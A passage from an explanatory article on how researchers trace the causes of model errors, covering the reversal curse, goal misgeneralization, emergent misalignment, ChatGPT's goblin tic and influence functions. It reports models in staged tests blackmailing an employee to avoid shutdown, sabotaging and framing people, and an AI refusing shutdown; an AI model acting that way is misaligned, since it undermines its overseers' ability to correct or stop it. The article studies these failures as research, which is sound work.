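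The added statements also taught the model, within a few training steps, to copy the name that follows "wife of", which gives "The wife of Bob is Bob". Training soon suppressed this shortcut, but it slowly returned, and Ma and colleagues think it is one reason accuracy stopped rising at about 50 per cent.

### Making the first name something to predict

Next-word training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the probability of "Bob" given "Alice". It does not directly raise the probability of "Alice" given "Bob", because the model predicts "Alice" before it has read "Bob". On this account, the training objective causes the error.

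*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares next-word training with two alternatives. In the first, masked training, the network predicts hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. The second keeps an ordinary left-to-right model but puts a copy of each fact, with a word blanked out, before the full version. If a fact names Alice before Bob, the model has already processed "Bob" in the copy when it reaches "Alice" in the full sentence.

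Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The table gives percentage accuracy on reversed questions about facts that appeared in only one direction. For the last column, the researchers never hid a fact's source, which is the name that comes first.

| Facts | Next-word | Masked | Blanked copies | Source never hidden |
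|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | about 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Invented words | about 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | about 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are the most informative result. Those models still had to predict hidden words, but never the source from the rest of the fact, so masking alone was not enough. The comparison between the middle columns is weaker evidence because, for the invented words and celebrities, the masked model was BERT and the other was Gemma 3, and the two differ in size, architecture and pretraining.

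It is also debatable whether the blanked copies change the objective, since the loss is still next-word prediction and only the text is different. Coda-Forno and colleagues count the method as a change of objective, while Ma and colleagues list training on masked variants among the data remedies. In *Reversal Invariance*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the next-word loss does not favour either direction. If every text were written backwards, a model could reach the same loss after some relabelling. The direction of the error would then come from the order in which people write. But next-word prediction trains the model only in that order, whichever it is, so the objective still contributes.

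Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the repaired models' internal representations. A fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell such a pair from a pair of separate facts. This suggests that the models had stored the reverse as an additional fact. If so, masked training removes the error without giving the model a general ability to reverse facts. However, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear link is possible.

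### The binding problem

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the architectural explanation. In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept. A transformer forms one representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write her name. Wang and Sun conjecture that the architecture does too little to connect the two, so what the model learns about Mary as an answer is unavailable when she is the subject of a question.

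To test this, they first replaced each person's name with a single unit that had its own learned representation. They trained an ordinary transformer to predict the second person in each fact from the first, using both directions for some people and only one for the rest. With 50,000 people in the first group, the model ranked the right answer near the top on reversed questions. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the right answer's position, was about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers gave everybody a two-part name, accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent, however many layers the model had.

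Names also cause interference. People with similar names activate some of the same neurons, so a training step about one person alters what the model has stored about another. Let a and b be the representations of two people, α and β the neuron activities that produce them, L the loss and η the size of the training step. Then a changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the correction that a needs. The second comes from b and is zero only if the two activity patterns do not overlap.

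As a remedy, Wang and Sun first had the model predict an internal representation of the next person instead of the person's name, a design called JEPA. This alone greatly improved reversal, but performance fell as more people shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer, which gives different names almost entirely separate neurons, improved performance again.

This is good evidence that the architecture matters, but the remedy also changed the training objective, because JEPA came with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for picking the right person out of a batch. The researchers also had to specify where in the network each person's representation would form, and they acknowledge that their solution relies heavily on such help.

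### What a successful fix proves

Even when changing the objective reduces an error, the size of the reduction can depend on the architecture. Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order, show less of the reversal curse than next-word models do, and researchers often credit the masked objective. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in that explanation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Hiding the first word of "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches a model to put Alice before Bob. The reversed question requires the model to put Alice after Bob, and it isn't obvious why learning the first task should help with the second.

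Their answer involves the position encoding, the part of the design that represents word order. In a one-layer model, Bob's contribution to the score for Alice is α × Y, where Y is how strongly Bob suggests Alice and α is the attention weight from the blank to Bob. If position affects only α, the model can reuse the Y it learned in one order in the other. If position also changes the representation of Bob, Y depends on Bob's position, and much of what the model learned in one order does not transfer to the other.

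Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in a single order, varying only the position encoding. All the models got at least 98 per cent of forward questions right. On reversed questions, accuracy was 11.5 per cent with absolute positions, which alter the representation of each letter; 43.1 per cent with RoPE, which rotates the vectors used to calculate attention; and 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance.

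Each row of the next table describes an experiment that seems to identify a different cause.

| Study | What changed | Reversal before | Reversal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Training statements | about 0% | about 50% |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, celebrities | Blanked copies before each fact | about 0% | 45% |
| Wang and Sun | Names replaced by single units | 0.0% | mean reciprocal rank about 0.95 |
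| Jeon and colleagues | Position encoding | 11.5% | 99.8% |

These results are compatible because an error can depend on several conditions at once. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a model fails only if its training text states a fact in one order and its objective trains it only in that order. Stating the facts in both orders removes the whole error, and so does switching to a masked objective. If we credited each factor with the share of the error that disappears when we change it, the data and the objective would each account for 100 per cent. The Shapley value would assign half to each, but that equal split is a convention.

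If changing one factor removes an error, that factor mattered with everything else unchanged, but it may not have been the only cause or the main one. This limit applies to even the most careful experiments, including the controlled comparisons of training text and architecture in small language models.

A failed fix can also mislead. Wang and Sun found that a standard transformer still failed after they added memory layers, but that the same layers helped a great deal when combined with JEPA. A developer who tried the memory layers first might have wrongly concluded that interference between names was harmless, because another fault masked its effect.

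A fix can also work without correcting anything that had gone wrong. Glasses help a short-sighted person see, but a lack of glasses doesn't cause short-sightedness. Similarly, ordinary text rarely contains sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and it would be odd to call their absence a defect in the training data.

For these reasons, the question of what caused an error often has no single answer, though more specific questions do. The data explain why a model fails when another, trained on both orders, succeeds, while the objective explains why it fails when a masked model trained on the same text succeeds. Two researchers can therefore agree about the result of every experiment and still blame different things, because each is comparing the failing model with a different successful one.

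### Many models that fit equally well

The cause of an error is hardest to assign when the training data do not determine what the model should do. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and contrast it with structural failure. As an example of structural failure, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A model trained on photographs that include these marks has to use the ink to reach the lowest possible error, so every well-trained model should have the same defect when the ink is missing. In an underspecified problem, the same training could equally well have produced a model without the defect.

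They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate only that difference from early case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second. A forecaster who fits only the early counts could get either answer, depending on where the fitting procedure starts.

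The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet with the same data, architecture and objective. They changed only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Accuracy on standard test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

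They also trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally good at the task but differed in how closely they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The random seed explains why some versions relied on the stereotype more than others, but all of them relied on it to some extent, probably because of the text they were trained on.

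### The agent that ran right

A learner often reaches the same solution to an underspecified problem each time it is trained, rather than one determined by chance, and that solution tends to be simple.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of such levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, and that small advantage may have come from dodging monsters and lava.

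In training, an agent that sought the coin would have earned exactly the same reward as one that ran right. Yet Langosco and colleagues saw agents run right with several random seeds, so chance does not explain the behaviour. A structural failure would also produce the same defect in identically trained models, so a consistent inductive bias can make an underspecified problem look like a structural one.

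Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when that goal uses simpler features than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which gave it no reason to treat colour as more important than shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

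The CoinRun agent learned two wrong goals at once. One part of it chose actions, and another estimated future reward. The second part gave high values to places beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times. Both parts had learned from the same levels and rewards, so the data alone cannot explain why their goals differed.

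Small changes to the data reduced the error. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Changing the objective can help too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner. Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can produce that mouse.

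The alternative from Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a maze and the most it could have got. An adversary looks for the mazes with the greatest regret, and the agent trains to make even that regret small. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes. They prove that an agent within ε of the optimum on this objective is within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available mazes. Existing training methods only approximate this, and their agents sometimes still ran to the corner, though less often than agents trained in the ordinary way.

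This remedy is a new objective, but it works by changing which mazes the agent trains on. It also needs a simulator that can produce mazes with the cheese in other places and reward the agent correctly in them. Data and objective are hard to separate here, as they were when Miao and Kearns repeated training examples to change a model's calibration.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models sometimes generalise too broadly from a narrow set of examples. If developers fine-tune a model on code with security holes, it may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and that its explanation is still contested.

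Underspecification is one possible explanation, because a model that only writes bad code and a model that behaves badly in general would both fit the insecure code examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than narrow misbehaviour. If so, this would be another case of a learner adopting the easier solution.

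Li and colleagues emphasise the data. They rewrote training examples in a new format while keeping the content. In one set, a user asked the model what music it liked, and it said it liked out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asked for a short program that returned the same sentence. They also turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent.

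Li and colleagues then tested whether the spread of misbehaviour was predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the planned training examples in the model's internal representations. After training, the closer questions drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 for the original models. Distance made no such difference when they prompted a model to play an evil character, and they take this as evidence against the popular idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

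The experiments show that the content of the harmful examples is only part of the explanation. The distances between questions come from the original model, whose pretraining and design determine which questions it represents as similar. The effects of the same harmful examples could therefore spread differently in another model. The measurements are also rough, because another language model scored the answers for harmfulness and its scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings.

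### Cost, generality and normal practice

Someone who has to repair a system can accept that an error has several causes and still ask which one to change. The answer sometimes depends on how much work each change takes. Moving the coin in a few simulated levels is easy, while nobody has a reliable way to design a network that learns to head for the coin rather than in a particular direction. Writing 100 facts both ways is also easy, but doing so for a web-sized corpus would be a large job, and Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that it may distort the statistics of the language.

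It also matters how far a repair generalises. Writing facts in reverse helps with those facts, and Ma and colleagues' statements worked poorly for long names. Wang and Sun's design, by contrast, let a model combine facts stored in its weights to solve arithmetic problems involving up to about 6,500 facts. The model did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading systems of the time, which had all the facts in their prompts. This suggests that the design addresses a more basic weakness, though so far only in artificial settings where every name belongs to exactly one thing.

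People also tend to call something the cause if it departed from normal practice. An investigator blames a fire on a faulty wire rather than the oxygen in the room, although the fire needed both. Developers routinely fine-tune models but rarely use harmful examples, so by this standard it is fair to blame the data for emergent misalignment, even if the model's inductive bias determines how far the harm spreads.

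The same standard does not single out a cause of the reversal curse, since text in its natural order, next-word prediction and transformers are all normal choices. It does not settle the case of CoinRun either, where the game puts every coin at the end of the level by default. Moving some of the coins is an easy remedy, but its success does not mean that the original levels contained a mistake.

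## How are causes traced in large language models?

The researchers who studied the reversal curse and CoinRun could retrain their models many times, changing one thing at a time. Companies that build chatbots can rarely afford this, because training a leading model even once is very expensive. When such a model behaves oddly, its developers have to work from usage records, partial experiments and repairs. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each published an investigation of this kind.

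### Goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, while "gremlin" rose by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming at first, but GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more.

Most of the mentions came from one setting. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, Nerdy, had a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation) that told it to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore

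(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a habit copied from the Internet would have been spread more evenly. That doesn't quite follow, since a model trained only on Internet text might also bring up goblins when told to be playful and nerdy. The figure told investigators where to look, but it could not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

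OpenAI then examined the rewards, using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give the answers with these words higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Because the answers were to the same tasks, the difference can't be due to some tasks being about goblins. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which may explain their higher scores. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answers again would have tested this. Either way, training made answers with goblins more likely, so the fault was in the objective, as it is when a test rewards guessing.

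That did not explain the third of mentions that came from outside Nerdy, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have tripled from 1 to 3 per thousand without it. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. This is probably right, though something else in training could have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was correct.

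### When a habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread by training two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then counting mentions under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39 per cent under other prompts. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under others.

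Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four habits and 15 training prompts, for a total of 120 models. A habit usually spread less if the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from the one it has without an added system prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between this distance and how little the habit spread was 0.72.

By that pattern, a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt should have had a mostly local effect. But the models' earlier training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, and then trained it again under another prompt, the gap between that prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. The comparison is loose, because they taught the habit with examples whereas OpenAI's model learned it from rewards, but it suggests that a habit spreads more easily once it has entered a model's general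 training.

The objective also affects the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the answers the model gives by default:

loss = loss on the goblin examples + D(p₀‖p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities under the default prompt and p gives the new model's. With the same goblin examples, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 per cent. So the examples alone do not determine how far a habit will spread.

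### From a reward to a dataset

OpenAI also uses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

A fault in one model's objective can become a fault in a later model's training data. Suppose a model would normally mention goblins in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and a badly designed reward raises that to 10. If developers then train a new model to imitate those answers, the ideal predictor for the new data will also mention goblins in 10 of every 1,000, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. A better architecture would only copy that rate more exactly.

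GPT-5.5 seems to be such a case. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. But OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the old reward may still have been in use, and the published evidence doesn't show how much of the effect came from the reward and how much from the data. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It needed to do both, because the data already contained goblins and the reward would have produced more of them.

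A behavior that persists after training data is filtered may still come from that data, because filtering can miss part of what a model learns from it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on records of AI agents instructed to misbehave. Deleting the harmful actions from the records did not stop the fine-tuned models from misbehaving. The tendency may have survived in the agents' choice of tools or the order of their steps, but the experiments did not establish which.

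### Blackmail in staged tests

Anthropic was investigating something more serious. In tests before and after its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, and so did models from other companies. In one fictional scenario, the model reads a company's emails, learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and discovers that he is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

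- Anthropic's training for good conduct had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other parts of training, such as the training meant to make the model more capable.
- Safety training had not covered situations like these, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

Anthropic's researchers now think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in tests largely because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools such as email.

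Kutasov and colleagues tested for this gap directly. They took training exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Including these exercises in training made the model improve somewhat faster on the staged tests. The user requests were unchanged, so the wider range of settings must have helped.

Researchers changed the name of the AI in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and that the model reverted to earlier behavior when it played a different character. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude.

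Kutasov and colleagues have a weaker case against the other two explanations, conduct training and capability training. They put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning and found that behaviour kept improving, even in the version with no special preparation. They concluded that neither kind of training was the source. But this run used only exercises aimed at preventing harm. It is evidence that such exercises do not encourage blackmail, but it can't show what happens when a model is rewarded for solving coding or mathematics problems.

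### Good conduct with and without reasons

To find a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time on average. Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens) in which the AI always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

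Next, they gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the training answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The AI in these examples still behaved well, but it also discussed its values and explained its choices. The rate fell to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples did not explain the drop. However, the answers may have differed in ways other than the added discussion of values and explanations.

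A very different dataset worked about as well with only 3 million tokens. It consisted of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

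The model succeeded after training on data very unlike the tests, which suggests that it learned something more general than how to pass them. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

All this is compatible with a gap in safety training. But good examples could also have suppressed a habit caused by a faulty reward, since a fix can work without removing the original cause.

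### Were stories about evil AI the source?

Anthropic was more specific in public, saying it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Leistner, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*).

The closest experiment used invented stories about AIs that behave well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat examples. The model misbehaved significantly less in the tests, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. So text of the kind used in pretraining can change how a model behaves in these tests. But the experiment did not test the effect of removing stories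 about AIs that behave badly.

A forum post, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, objects to the claim on these grounds. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps bring it about. In the discussion below the post, its writer offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have copied stories about human blackmailers, playing a disgruntled employee in a plot full of obvious clues, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency.

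One reader defended Anthropic by pointing out that the benefit of the stories survived later training, which suggests that pretraining has a lasting influence. The reader added that the best remedy for a problem need not match its cause. Both points are fair, but they support pretraining in general as the source, and pretraining also includes stories about human blackmailers. To test whether text about evil AI is the cause, someone would have to pretrain a model without it.

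### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI replaced by other documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

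The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. One set of questions was based on articles and the other on a textbook. The researchers had written the invented documents to match only the first set. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
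| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced bad choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is the most direct evidence that such text contributes to bad behaviour. However, the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result does not show which of them mattered. A more specific test, adding documents about badly behaved AIs, had a small effect on one set of questions and none on the other. Even the model trained on those documents did not clearly choose bad actions more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

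After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct later. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

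In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a team at OpenAI tried the same invented documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, the team trained one version on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on a similar amount about badly behaved AIs, and gave a third version neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

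The three versions ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, but the gaps between them were narrower than in the smaller models. The two kinds of document had similar effects on most conversational tests. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

One of the conversational tests was a version of the blackmail scenario. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, but OpenAI reports that documents about badly behaved AIs also led to better behaviour than no documents. This is evidence against the idea that stories about bad AIs simply teach models to be bad, which would have made blackmail more common. The documents may instead have made the model more alert to safety, or to the possibility that it was being tested.

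Blackmail was also the only conversational test on which behaviour did not improve during the reinforcement learning. That training consisted of the kind of capability exercises missing from Anthropic's run, so it remains possible that such exercises contributed to Claude's behaviour. Neither experiment settles Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI added text without removing any, and Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to act as agents.

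### Estimating the influence of one example

Retraining a model without each suspect document would take far too long, so researchers try to estimate the result. The usual tool is the influence function. Let θ be a model's weights after training on N examples, and θ₋ᵢ the weights it would have had without example i. If f measures some behaviour, such as the log probability of a particular answer, then

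f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the weights. The Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around θ, and its inverse converts gᵢ into a change in the weights. The gradient of f, written q, converts that weight change into a change in behaviour.

The simplest case is a model with one weight, trained with the loss ½(θ − z)² to predict the average of 100 numbers z. Suppose the average is 5 and one number is 15. Then g is 5 − 15 = −10, while H and q are both 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 15 will change the average by −10/100 = −0.1. The true change is −10/99, or about −0.101.

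The formula is much less reliable for a large network. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which seldom happens. The Hessian is also too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score then describes how a trained model would respond to giving an example a little more weight, which is not quite the same as the effect of retraining without it.

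One result from influence functions seems to support Anthropic's explanation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined a reply in which an AI refused to be shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, one of the most influential passages was a science-fiction scene in which a man keeps his hand near the cutoff switch of a spaceship's computer called Hal. But the scene also contains the words "I enjoy working with human beings", and the AI's reply included "I enjoy living and learning". The passage's influence score can't show whether the plot or the wording mattered, or whether a model trained without the scene would have answered differently.

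### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to check attribution scores. Researchers can leave out chosen examples and retrain the model, or they can train models on random subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict those models' outputs.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out training examples on small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they scored every sentence by its influence on the model's preference for correct grammar. They set aside sentences that contained the pattern itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained a new model. For comparison, they trained other models without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The experiment used 270 models in total.

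Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more in every case, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on another pattern by only 0.3. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on test sentences that they had not used to calculate the scores.

This is good evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter, including some that people would not have suspected. For example, the sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was among those that helped models use reflexive pronouns in more complicated sentences. But the researchers warn that the scores do not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

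In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed text about a known grammatical pattern or fact from the training data and retrained the model to confirm which test items depended on that text. They then checked whether influence functions could find it. Results for grammar varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern, compared with at most 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns. A simple keyword search found the reflexive examples every time.

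Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some of those sentences may have helped the model guess the answer. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame" for the people who supplied the data.

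Redundancy is another problem. Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 stories with the same lesson, and any 100 of them would have been enough for it to learn that lesson. Removing one story would change nothing, so each might have an influence score close to zero, even though removing all of them would change the model's behaviour. Stories about evil AI are numerous and often alike, so low scores for single stories would not show that the stories have little influence as a group.

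*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the one that supports the claim they want to make.

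### Experiments that could settle a disputed case

Developers could learn much about the cause of the goblins from four training runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing the Nerdy reward and keeping or removing the creature words in the fine-tuning data. If goblins remained common with either one present and disappeared only when both were removed, then either one alone would be enough to keep them common. The runs could use a small model, since small models can also overuse a word.

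The blackmail case needs more. Anthropic would have to compare a model trained like Claude 4 with versions that differ in one respect each.

| What the new version leaves out | What a lower blackmail rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Text that portrays AI as evil | This text contributed, as Anthropic claims |
| Stories of human blackmail and revenge | The model was copying people |
| The same amount of randomly chosen text | Changing the data at all lowers the rate, so the other removals prove little |
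| Reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics | Capability training contributed |

Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, the same safety training as Claude 4, and the original blackmail tests. A version without stories about either evil AI or human blackmailers would also be useful, in case either kind alone can teach the behaviour.

Cost is the main obstacle. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and a model that can act as an agent would take far more. Researchers could save money by using influence scores to choose which text to remove and by making the change late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that documents added at that stage had the largest effect on models that had not yet had post-training. But a model already trained on the stories may still be influenced by them, so a late change can't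 fully replace pretraining without them.
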